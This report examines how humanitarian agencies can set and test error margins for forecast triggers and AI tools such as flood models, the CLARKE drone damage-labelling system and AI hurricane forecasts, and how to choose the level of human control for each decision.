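The national society writes the protocol using data from the weather service and the disaster authorities. A validation committee reviews it, and an IFRC manager gives final approval. The committee includes the Climate Centre, the Red Cross and Red Crescent's forecasting specialists. The debate over whether the forecast is good enough happens at this stage, so that nobody has to reopen it when a storm is three days away.

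Money that is released automatically can still arrive late. When Typhoon Fung-wong approached in November 2025, the Philippine Red Cross requested its funds on 6 November. The typhoon struck on the 9th and the money arrived on the 11th, partly because the activation fell on a weekend. Staff started work with the society's own cash and reached 176 of the 224 households they had planned to help. Their review afterwards considered moving the trigger from 72 hours before landfall to four or five days to gain time, but rejected the idea because forecasts that far ahead are too uncertain and would lead to more errors.

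### Which actions are worth taking in vain

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues start from the cost-loss rule, with one addition. Acting in vain can cost more than acting before a real flood, because staff have to take supplies back to the warehouse and the agency may lose credibility. Call that extra cost ΔC. If a trigger produces a correct alerts and b false alarms over some period, an action is worthwhile when

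L × a > C × (a + b) + ΔC × b

Suppose distributing supplies costs $50,000, and clearing up after a false alarm costs another $10,000. Over the life of the plan, the agency expects to distribute supplies four times, two of them for false alarms. The total cost is then $220,000, so each distribution that precedes a flood has to prevent more than $110,000 in losses. The fund must also hold the full $220,000. If the agency budgets only for the two real floods, it will run out of money halfway through the plan.

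Comparing the error rate that users will tolerate with a system's past performance can save an agency from building something nobody will use. In a trial of rainfall alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, so 75% of actions would have been in vain. Emergency responders had indicated that if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct, they could only raise awareness. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also report that 86% of the responders who received the alerts called them useful, but only 59% took any action.

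### How the Uganda pilot tested its triggers

In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) applied the method in the Teso region of north-eastern Uganda, where two rivers flood villages and only one had a gauge. They used forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide hydrological model that nobody had calibrated for either river.

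The researchers first set the danger level, the river flow that counts as a flood. Nobody knew what flow caused damage, so they plotted the model's estimates of past flow against eight flood records in humanitarian databases and 13 newspaper reports. They chose the 95th percentile, a flow that the river exceeds on 5% of days, and acknowledge that they judged this by eye. Between 2009 and 2014, the estimated flow passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the years with recorded disasters in the area. A level below the 93rd percentile would have counted years without disasters as flood years, and one above the 99th would have left very few flood years.

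The tolerated rate came from workshops with the Uganda Red Cross disaster managers who would have to act. The managers discussed what would follow from acting successfully, failing to act, and acting in vain, then estimated for each action how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. About a quarter would not accept a single unnecessary evacuation, and the team dropped evacuation from the plan. For the three actions below, the managers agreed on about five times in ten.

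| Action | Days needed | Days it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and other vulnerable items and move them to high ground | 7 | 30 |

Both answers are open to doubt. Someone who accepts no evacuations in vain can act only when a forecast is certain. No model provides such a forecast, so a tolerance of zero in effect rules out using forecasts. The researchers point out that people asked for a probability often say 50% when they mean that they don't know. By the cost-loss rule, a tolerance of 50% also makes sense only for actions that prevent losses of more than twice their cost.

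The last column of the table affects how to count errors. If a flood arrived five days after the forecast date, a forecaster would record a false alarm, but chlorine tablets that last 30 days would still be in the house. The researchers therefore counted an action as in vain only if no flood came while the action was still useful. They also assumed that the Red Cross would not repeat an action during that time, so ten high forecasts in a wet fortnight count as one action. A forecast that is poor at timing can pass this test, but it could fail badly if the action were a one-night evacuation.

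They then compared 2,014 days of past forecasts with the gauge readings. The record contained too few floods to check whether, for example, floods followed 50% forecasts half the time, so they worked out what would have happened if the Red Cross had acted every time the forecast reached a given probability. To see how much the result depended on chance, they built 10,000 alternative records by drawing 60-day blocks at random from the real one, and calculated the share of actions in vain in each.

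| Trigger: forecast probability of a flood | Chance that more than half of actions are in vain |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% |

Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% reduces the risk of breaking the agreed limit by only six percentage points. The test does not count missed floods, and a higher trigger will usually miss more of them. On these figures, the lowest trigger is the easiest to justify, unless donors consider a one-in-four risk of breaking the limit too high. Setting a minimum hit rate as well as a tolerated rate of acting in vain would have made that trade-off explicit.

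The pilot's first action, in November 2015, was to distribute purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags. Flooding followed in one of the project areas.

### False activations in the simplified protocols

In 2022 the IFRC introduced a simplified protocol, with a budget of about CHF 200,000 and less strict trigger requirements. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) found that national societies had submitted 46 of these protocols, and 21 had been approved by June 2025. Five had been activated. The hazard occurred in Kazakhstan (a cold wave), Greece (a heatwave) and Nigeria (a flood), but not in Djibouti or Nepal, where societies had prepared for floods.

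Two false activations out of five is 40%, which would be within the Uganda managers' limit. But this is very weak evidence, because even if all five protocols had been alike, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Late activations were as common as false ones. In two of the three real events, activation came much closer to the event than planned, and the review concludes that societies missed opportunities to protect people. An agency that records only whether the event happened would count both late activations as successes.

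In Djibouti, the forecast reached the trigger on 14 November 2023 and the national society carried out its early actions from the 16th to the 23rd, but the flood peak never came. The society started with its own money because the IFRC's took seven days to arrive. The review lists false activations among the risks to the fund's finances and to communities' trust. However, the IFRC has not adopted a common minimum standard for triggers that everyone understands and applies, so reviewers have little basis for calling 40% too many.

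The list of activations also leaves out disasters for which no protocol was activated. When severe floods hit Pakistan in September 2025, the simplified protocol for the Kabul River basin did not reach its threshold. Much of the damage in the province came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas in the plan. A larger protocol for the Chenab and Indus rivers reached its triggers on 29 and 31 August, before it had received its final signature. German funders paid for the early action instead. Without that money, the unsigned protocol would have helped people along those rivers no more than a model that missed the flood.

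### AI forecasts inside a trigger

Nigeria's 2025 flood plan used an AI forecast as one input to its trigger for releasing aid money. Government bodies and aid agencies agreed on the plan in July 2025 for the Benue River in Adamawa State. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025) describes the plan's thresholds as based on two sources, GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub, which uses AI to forecast river floods. The trigger was reached on 8 September and released $7 million. Within 72 hours, the World Food Programme had sent cash to more than 83,500 people.

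The forecast that the agencies recorded as crossing the threshold came from GloFAS, not Google's AI. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) describes it as a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days, but also says the plan specified a trigger 14 to 20 days ahead. OCHA's *Nigeria*, a workshop report from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, confirms that the flood came as predicted. One correct activation is almost no evidence of the plan's false alarm ratio, which neither WFP nor the Anticipation Hub gives.

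AI played a more direct part a year earlier in Nigeria's Kogi State, where the charity GiveDirectly used Flood Hub forecasts to pay people once at least 20% of their community's area was expected to flood (GiveDirectly, *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria*, 2025). It paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October 2024, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people did not get their money until 24 October because staff had paused payments to check identities.

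Those dates suggest a lead time of 15 to 53 days, but the forecast cannot account for all of it. Google forecasts river floods at most seven days ahead, so the earlier payments must have followed an earlier rise in the water. Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (Diaz and Royz, 2025) claims only that cash arrived at least five to seven days before the peak. There were no false alarms, but even a trigger that fired at random would have had none, because all 53 communities flooded that year. The charity had chosen them as the most flood-prone in the area.

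The best-documented errors are from the Philippines, where a UN plan for typhoons has since 2021 used a machine-learning model from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, to predict how many houses a storm will destroy. According to the Netherlands Red Cross's *Model Report* (2022), a summary of an outside review, the model did not predict an extreme event for Typhoon Goni in 2020 until a few hours before landfall. For Typhoon Phanfone in 2019, its forecast reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late for any humanitarian action. The plan needs 72 hours' notice, so both count as missed events. The reviewers asked the agencies to state how much over- or underestimation was acceptable, how much weight the model had in the decision, and what staff should do if it failed.

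### Automatic triggers and expert judgement

The main argument for a fully automatic trigger is that it removes the delay and fear of blame that held back money for Somalia. If a committee has to meet first, its members must decide again whether to act, with less time and more at stake. A rule that staff always follow also produces a record that the agency can use to correct the threshold.

A committee's veto does not reduce errors unless its members know something that is not in the forecast. Suppose a trigger would release money ten times, five of them for floods that never come, and nervous officials block four releases roughly at random. They will stop about two false alarms and two correct alerts. Half of the remaining releases will still be false alarms, and about two more floods will arrive with no help in place.

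Sometimes, though, people have information that the model lacks. In Kogi, residents reported water levels every day, and GiveDirectly believes their reports caught early floods that the AI alone might have missed. A trigger can also depend on information that stops arriving. Colombia's protocol for people fleeing armed conflict relies partly on official documents, which armed groups sometimes delay or suppress. Pakistan's floods came by a route that the plan did not include. The IFRC review therefore recommends clear guidance on whether a society may activate a protocol when the formal trigger has not been reached, who may decide, and what information they need.

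The current UN plan for the Philippines combines the two approaches. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) uses a wind forecast three to seven days ahead and a damage forecast from the 510 model at least 72 hours ahead. If either reaches its threshold, the plan is activated immediately, and people cannot block it. If neither does but the weather bureau reports or forecasts a super typhoon with winds of at least 185 km/h, the agencies meet and can agree to activate the plan.

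The agencies used this last route for Typhoon Fung-wong. ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025) records that they released nearly $6 million on 6 November, based on an official forecast of 195 km/h winds. A plan that relied on the 510 model alone would have released nothing. That does not necessarily mean the model was wrong, since the storm was heading for northern Luzon and the plan's damage thresholds cover three regions further south.

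This is the better design for most agencies, with two additions. Activations that people add should count towards the same tolerated rate as the automatic ones, or the rate will not limit anything. A duty officer should also be able to stop a release caused by a technical fault, such as a stuck river gauge. This kind of plan covers when a whole programme starts, so agencies need a separate rule for when to pass a single case to a person.

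### What a written margin contains

An agency can write its margin on one page. The invented example below is for a district that plans to distribute water kits before floods.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Release $50,000 to distribute water kits in two sub-districts. Not valid for ordering evacuations. |
| Event definition | Flow above the danger level at the named gauge, after the four days needed for distribution and within the following 30 days. |
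| Measure | Share of distributions in vain, and share of floods for which the kits arrived in time. |
| Tolerated rates | At most 5 in 10 distributions in vain. Kits in place before at least 7 in 10 floods. No releases caused by technical faults. |
| Period | The past 15 years of forecasts before approval, then every activation and missed flood during the five-year plan. |
| Owner | The head of disaster management, with a named deputy. |
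| Review date | 1 March each year, and after any activation, missed flood or change to the model. |

The use has to be narrow because tolerance depends on the action. The Uganda managers accepted five water distributions in vain out of ten, but many would not accept even one evacuation in vain. The event definition includes the four days so that a warning like the one for Phanfone counts as a miss.

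The period needs the most care. OCHA expects the 510 model's damage forecast to reach its threshold about once in 3.4 years, which means one or two activations in a five-year plan. Two cases are too few to check a tolerated rate of 50%, so most of the evidence has to come from running the current model on past weather. That evidence goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model. The GloFAS version in the Uganda study had been updated several times before the study appeared, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues advise recalculating both the danger level and the trigger after each update. The owner should therefore require the supplier to report every new version, and should have authority to suspend the automatic trigger until someone has repeated the test.

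## Testing whether a system stays within its margin

Once an agency has written down a margin, it has to test whether the system stays within it. CLARKE, which labels damage in drone images, is a useful case because its developers at Texas A&M University have published results from the laboratory, two hurricanes and a large exercise, though some of the scores are easy to misread.

CLARKE overlays known building outlines and road lines on a map stitched from drone photographs. One model labels each building using the Joint Damage Scale: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or "un-classified" where the outline contains no obvious building. A separate model labels stretches of road.

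### The laboratory test on unseen disasters

In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (sUAS are small drones), Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe how they chose the building model. They trained eight candidates on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters, then tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others: Hurricanes Michael and Idalia, the Mayfield tornado and the Mussett Bayou fire.

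Keeping whole disasters out of the training data makes the test harder and more realistic. Buildings in one disaster share the same light, roof types and kind of damage, so a model tested on the next street of a town it trained on would score better than it would in a new disaster.

The best candidate had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random labels, so it was much better than chance but still made many mistakes. Macro F1 is an average over the damage categories, so it doesn't show which categories the mistakes were in. An agency should ask for the score in each category its decision depends on.

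### Use after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In August and September 2024 the team used this model in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. It labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time, and team members inspected every output before sending anything to emergency managers.

These figures measure how fast the model was, but not how often it was right. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, state that their account of the deployment is not a study of accuracy. They report that in every case the images took about a day to reach the model, so the 18 minutes were a small part of the wait. At Dekle Beach, the images arrived at a much reduced resolution because the wireless connection was poor. Each pixel covered 25.3 centimetres, compared with 12.7 in the coarsest drone images in the team's data collection. The team judged the Dekle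 Beach results invalid and withheld them. The 415 buildings appear to include those at Dekle Beach, so some of the labels never reached anyone who could use them.

The team later ran the model on the full-resolution images, and 82.6% of the labels changed. Moving the building outlines to match the photographs changed 39.1% of the labels. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of 46 buildings, the number whose outlines the team corrected. Manzini, Perali and Murphy describe the second change as a performance loss of at least 39.1%, which goes beyond the evidence, because a changed label shows that at least one of the two answers was wrong but not which one. In the laboratory, using uncorrected outlines lowered the macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524.

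An automatic resolution check would have rejected the Dekle Beach images, but it would not have helped in Pennsylvania. The state emergency agency there asked the team to run the model on aircraft images of flooding from the remains of Debby. The model did poorly even though the resolution was high enough, at 9 to 11 centimetres per pixel. The developers think this was probably because the model had never been trained on images of mountainous country.

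### Building damage in the CURSE exercise

Florida State University ran the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE) on 19 May 2026, which gave the developers more new maps. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine missions, seven in Florida and two in Missouri, that photographed 320 buildings. The building model had a micro F1 of 0.834, but no disaster had taken place and only 31 of the buildings had any damage.

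Since micro F1 equals accuracy here, 267 labels were right and 53 were wrong. Labelling all 320 buildings "no damage" would have got 289 right, a score of 0.903.

That comparison assumes that all 289 undamaged outlines contained a building. Some may have been empty, in which case "un-classified" was the right label and "no damage" was wrong. CLARKE would beat the blanket answer only if more than 22 of the 289 were empty.

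The score also leaves open how well CLARKE recognised damage. The table shows two very different models that would both score 0.834.

| | Wrong on all 31 damaged buildings | Right on all 31 damaged buildings | "No damage" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on damaged buildings | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Errors on undamaged buildings | 22 | 53 | 0 |
| Correct labels | 267 | 267 | 289 |
| Micro F1 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.903 |

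Manzini and colleagues include a confusion matrix, a grid that counts each true label against each predicted one. The totals above limit its entries, but only its rows for damaged buildings give the hit rate. An agency should read those rows before the summary score. But 31 buildings is a very small sample. A model would have to be right about at least 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that its hit rate is above 80%.

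The developers conclude that CLARKE's building assessment is "mature", citing the F1 score, the results in Missouri and the fact that nobody had to move the building outlines by hand. This is a reasonable verdict on the workflow, since the exercise showed that the software can process a new map in about three and a half minutes without breaking down in an unfamiliar state. But it is premature for damage detection, because the exercise did not show that the model finds damaged buildings reliably. The developers themselves write that they could not fully evaluate its predictions and that the exercise was not a realistic test of the model.

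The rise from 0.554 to 0.834 also doesn't show progress, because the scores come from different models and use different measures on different buildings. The building model in the exercise combined a vision transformer with a component called UperNet. Two models of that design scored 0.309 and 0.372 in the laboratory test. The version in the exercise may be better, but the exercise paper reports no new score for it on unseen disasters. An agency in Florida that wanted to rely on it should ask for one.

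### Road damage in the same exercise

The road model labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. It marked almost 18 of roughly 50 kilometres, and only about 2.5 kilometres could have been damaged. At least 86% of the marked length was therefore a false alarm, or about six kilometres marked wrongly for each one marked correctly. By the cost-loss arithmetic earlier in this report, checking every marked road is worthwhile only if an undetected blockage costs more than seven times as much as a check.

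Shadows, dark asphalt and overhanging trees all caused errors in the model's output. The largest problem seems to have been road lines that did not match the photographs, so the model was analysing the verge. The developers concluded that the road tool was not ready for use.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) had earlier been more hopeful. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* reported that the road model had been useful after Debby and Helene, and called this "strong evidence of generalization". That judgement rested on sample images and conversations with users, and their laboratory results gave reason for caution. On unseen disasters, the model had an F1 of 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for totally blocked or destroyed ones, and 0.005 for partly damaged ones, which means it almost never identified partial damage correctly.

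An exercise held when there is no disaster is a good way to check a model for false alarms, though it is a weak test of whether the model misses damage. Drone crews normally fly where they expect damage, and the developers note that their training set has no map that is entirely undamaged. A county that sends drones over a wider area will produce many maps with no damage.

### What practitioners said they would accept

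The most quoted figure for error tolerance comes from tabletop exercises with emergency managers in Florida. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that participants were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day. The article does not say how many people took part or how they understood "accuracy".

The figure cannot serve as a margin in that form. A system that labelled every building in the CURSE exercise "no damage" would be useless, yet it would be 90% accurate and pass easily. The figure also allows half the labels to be wrong without distinguishing harmless errors, such as minor damage marked as major, from errors that leave people under rubble. The time limit, though generous, would have been hard to meet after Debby and Helene, when the images alone took about a day to arrive.

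The conversations after those hurricanes are more useful because they concern a specific task. People planning routes tolerated false alarms far better than missed damage. They went to look at any road marked as damaged and largely ignored the label for clear roads. They named no single acceptable score, and accepted more errors when the results came earlier. This supports a low alert threshold for road checks. It also means nobody would notice a blocked road the model had marked as clear until a vehicle reached it.

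Manzini, Perali and Murphy also trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised by how little the practitioners asked about accuracy. Only one question concerned the model's evaluation. Most practitioners wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing software and procedures. They may be able to tolerate errors, or they may have assumed that someone had already checked the model's accuracy. The exercise paper gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that emergency managers expect the products they receive to be correct, and form expectations about accuracy that developers have not corrected.

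Only 21 of the 91 trainees answered the survey afterwards. Nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. If the 21 were a random sample of such practitioners, the share expecting to use it could be anywhere from about 25% to 63%. But they were not, and the share among all 91 trainees could be anywhere from 10% to 87%, depending on how the other 70 would have answered. The answers also don't show how many errors the trainees would accept, because the question was about expected use.

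Small samples like these can suggest which kind of error to avoid and provide a first number to test, but they can't justify a margin for another agency or decision. An agency should ask its own staff how many errors they would accept for each action, as the Red Cross did in Uganda. It might ask a search team how many of ten buildings marked as destroyed could turn out to be intact before the team would stop using the map. It should then ask how many of ten destroyed buildings the map could leave unmarked.

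### How often the people who label images disagree

All of CLARKE's scores measure agreement with labels that people made by looking at photographs, and those labels are uncertain. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared labels from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, even when the researchers chose the satellite image that best matched the drone label. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from the type of image.

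Satellite labels showed less damage overall than drone labels, although both sources labeled about the same number of buildings as destroyed. Drone images are sharper and may be closer to the truth, but the researchers had no ground inspections to confirm this. Flood damage inside a house may not be visible from above.

Labels also change when more people look at them. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,128 labels by 187 people. Most of these people were high-school students, and they typically spent two seconds or less on each outline. One reviewer checked the labels, and then a committee checked them again.

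| Image source | Labels the committee changed after one review |
|---|---|
| Drone | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 20.86% |

For the aircraft and satellite images, most of these changes were to labels the reviewer had not changed. The study uses the committee's version as its reference, but nobody checked that version on the ground either.

A score from drone images is no evidence of how a system will do with satellite images. A difference of a few points between two products may also reflect the labelling more than the models. These limits matter most when nobody will correct the map on site. After Hurricane Laura, people mislabelled drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and the labels led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. Before using a map for demolition or aid, an agency should compare a sample of its labels with inspections on the ground.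 Manzini and Gottron say in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the CLARKE team is now making such a comparison with FEMA's assessments from Hurricane Ian.

### Verifying AI hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have a longer tradition of testing, and they build a baseline into the score. After each season the US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm's position and strength. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

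skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for forecasting a storm's track is a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. A forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of zero. If the baseline for the CURSE buildings is to predict "no damage" every time, it makes 31 errors and CLARKE makes 53, so CLARKE's skill is about −71%. Empty outlines would make that figure less negative, but an agency that saw it next to the 0.834 would still ask different questions than if it saw the 0.834 alone.

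The Hurricane Center also compares models only on the same set of forecasts, and leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time. If a model finishes too late for the forecaster's deadline, the comparison uses its previous run, adjusted to the storm's current position. The comparison therefore covers what a forecaster could have used at the time, which a vendor's test on archived data may not.

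The center first used the new AI weather models in its operations in the 2025 season. According to the National Weather Service, it tested them with its partners before using any for operational decisions, then gave them to forecasters as guidance. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the first two storms because the model was not yet available.

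ECMWF's AI model also had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had no skill in forecasting intensity. A coastal county that approved the model for its track accuracy, then used its wind forecasts to decide which shelters were safe, would have done as well with historical averages. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, writes that a correction introduced in August cut the 2025 intensity errors to a third in tests on past storms. The correction applied only to the model's single forecast, not to the ensemble that forecasters prefer, so the two need separate approval.

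The official verification for 2026 is not out yet. In preliminary figures to 6 September, which Lowry took from the former Hurricane Center forecaster James Franklin, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% below the official ones, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October the model placed the landfall of Hurricane Isaias in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One storm adds little to the statistics, but two seasons of results make a strong case for relying on this model's tracks.

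Average error doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next, which matters for evacuations. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts had the lowest errors but at first shifted far more between runs than the official ones. A county that needs three days to evacuate, relying on such forecasts, could order people out in the morning and call them back that evening. It should measure these shifts, as the Hurricane Center does, and set a separate limit for them.

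Calibration can also differ between lead times within one product. In 2025, the center's two-day forecasts of whether a storm would form in the Atlantic were well calibrated, but some of the lower probabilities in its seven-day forecasts were too low. An agency whose trigger uses the seven-day forecast would miss that fault if it checked only the two-day results.

### A test procedure

The following procedure is for an agency that wants to use damage maps to decide where search teams go first. Most of it also applies to forecasts and detection systems.

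1. Fix the model version, the decision it will inform, the margin for each output and a simple baseline. For a damage map, the baseline can be "no damage" everywhere, or the map staff would draw from the storm's track and local knowledge.
2. Test on whole disasters that the developer used neither for training nor for choosing between models. Count disasters as well as buildings. If the question is how the model will do next time, 4,000 buildings from four disasters are closer to four cases than to 4,000.
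3. List correct and wrong labels for each damage category, each disaster and each type of area or building, with the numbers behind every percentage. In the CURSE exercise, CLARKE failed on a long factory building, probably because its training data contained few large commercial buildings.
4. Check calibration. CLARKE reports a confidence score with its labels. If the scores are badly calibrated, staff should not use them to decide which buildings to check until the developer has corrected them.
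5. Create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Run the same map at lower resolution, with the outlines shifted by a few metres, and with photographs from early morning. Include an undamaged area and a landscape that is missing from the training data. Any condition that takes the results outside the margin becomes a written limit on use.
6. Run the whole chain in an exercise, from the drone's take-off to the search coordinator's screen, and time it. In the CURSE exercise, uploading a map took about an hour even with the mobile network intact.

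A system that passes still needs monitoring, because the next disaster may differ from all the test cases. Most of this monitoring should cover the buildings marked "no damage", since nobody will otherwise look at them. Suppose the agency has decided that at most 5% of those buildings may turn out to be damaged. For each new map, a trained reviewer checks 60 of them, chosen at random, against the photographs. At 20 seconds each, this takes 20 minutes. The agency stops using the map if seven or more of the 60 are damaged.

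| True share of "no damage" labels that are wrong | Chance that the check stops the map |
|---|---|
| 5% (at the margin) | 3% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 97% |

The rule rarely stops a system that keeps to its margin and almost always stops one that is four times worse. It will often miss one that is only twice as bad, so the agency should also add up the results over several maps. The check is also weak where damage is rare. If only 3% of buildings are damaged, a model that found none of them would still pass. Ground crews should therefore report every damaged building they find, so that the agency can count how many the map had marked.

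The system should stop before anyone draws a sample if the images are coarser than any in the tests, the outlines clearly miss the buildings, or the results are absurd for the event. One of the CURSE maps marked nearly 80% of its road length as totally damaged on an ordinary day in May, and a simple limit on that share would have caught the error.

Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues warn that if staff reject a system's output during a disaster, people will have to be moved at short notice to inspect more images than they can handle. The plan should therefore name who takes over when the system is stopped and which districts they inspect first. The system's owner should return it to use only after it passes a new test under the condition that made it fail.

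## Choosing which decisions need a person

A system that stays within its error margin still makes mistakes, so an agency has to decide which of the system's outputs may take effect before anyone has checked them. It should set the control level for each decision rather than for each piece of software. An agency can use the same damage map to send out a search team or to condemn a house, and those uses may need different levels.

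### The three control levels

The strictest level, which engineers call human-in-the-loop, requires a person to approve an action before it is taken. For example, if a flood model recommends evacuating a district, the evacuation doesn't begin until an official signs the order.

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself within set limits while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a group of search drones might divide a valley between them and change course as they find things, while an operator follows on a screen and can call them back.

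At the loosest level (human-out-of-the-loop), the system acts automatically and people review the action afterwards. Earthquake alerts work this way because strong shaking can arrive within seconds. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of electricity grids, where software must rebalance the load within milliseconds to stop one failure from causing others.

Approval and supervision differ in practice when nobody answers, because an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while a supervised action goes ahead. During a disaster the responsible person is often on another call, so an agency should choose whichever option does less harm when there is no answer.

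Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth arrangement, human-in-command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which a case must go to someone senior. They recommend it for crises, but it is better understood as a condition for the other three, because somebody has to set the limits at every level. Even the automatic triggers in the UN's typhoon plan for the Philippines carry out a decision that people made beforehand.

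### What should decide the level

Approval takes time, and reviewers block some correct actions along with the wrong ones. It is worth having when

wrong actions stopped × cost of a wrong action > right actions delayed × cost of the delay + right actions blocked × cost of not acting

Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right. A reviewer stops 15 of the 20 wrong ones but also blocks 4 of the right ones. The invented costs below are for closing a road underpass that may be flooding, where approval takes ten minutes, and for demolishing damaged houses, where it takes two weeks.

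| | Closing an underpass | Demolishing a house |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of delaying a right action | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of blocking a right action | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm that approval prevents (15 wrong actions) | $30,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Harm that approval causes (76 delays, 4 blocked actions) | $580,000 | $156,000 |

The software and the reviewer are equally good in both columns. The underpass should still close without waiting for anyone, while the demolition should wait for approval, mostly because the two decisions differ in how much time is available and how much harm a wrong action would do.

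Supervision helps only when a person can still stop or reverse the action. An officer who sees a dry road on the camera can lift the barrier again, which saves part of the $2,000. A demolition cannot be undone, so supervision would help there only if the plan included a waiting period. The officer should reopen an underpass only after seeing that it is dry, because reopening four flooded underpasses by mistake would cost $200,000, far more than the $30,000 that reopening the dry ones could save.

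These figures hold only in familiar conditions. In a new region, or with a failed sensor, more than 20 of the 100 proposals may be wrong, and the system's stated confidence may not reflect this. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore expect systems to switch between levels, and an agency can write the switch into its plan. However, people also judge worse in a crisis, because stress narrows their attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. As with a committee's veto over aid money, a person's approval helps in an unfamiliar case mainly when that person has information the model lacks, such as a report from a crew at the site.

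The formula also assumes that people have agreed how much each harm counts. If one caller gets the last available ambulance, another has to wait, and no test on past data can show how much weight each caller should have. People have to decide that, though they can often do so in advance by setting a rule.

### The SAPEA review

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) is an evidence review by SAPEA, a consortium of European academies that advises the European Commission. Eight experts drafted it in under six months at the request of the Commission's emergency coordination centre, and the Commission received it in December 2025.

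They found that AI works best on standardised tasks with plenty of data, in disasters that recur often, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. Their examples of these tasks are environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and processing social media posts. They recommend approaches other than AI for moral choices between competing interests, situations that depend on local knowledge, crises unlike anything in the training data, and building trust between people or institutions.

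The finding on damage assessment is too general to rely on for a particular product. A model can do well on one landscape and badly on the next, as CLARKE's results showed and SAPEA warns. The advice about new crises is partly out of date. SAPEA already noted progress in forecasting rare, extreme cyclones, and the 2026 comparison of AI models with ECMWF's ensemble also suggests progress. An agency should test how each system performs in unfamiliar conditions.

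The objection to AI making moral choices is more durable. SAPEA argues that many values are too abstract to express in a form software can use, that software cannot take part in democratic debate, and that it may have no mandate to decide such matters. Better models might weaken the first argument, but voters still could not hold them accountable for closing a town. In their response, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), the Commission's scientific advisors similarly stressed that AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*.

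Taken literally, this advice would rule out much useful software, since every alert threshold weighs some people's interests against others'. SAPEA proposes that people set thresholds and priorities before a crisis, independently of the tool that later applies them. It cites the trial after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as an example of the legal risk of not separating an uncertain forecast from the rule for acting on it.

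### What a system can do and what it ought to do

SAPEA also recommends defining a domain in which a system both can and ought to act. The idea comes from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). Makers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the car is designed to drive itself. The human driver is responsible outside that domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. They give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but should not.

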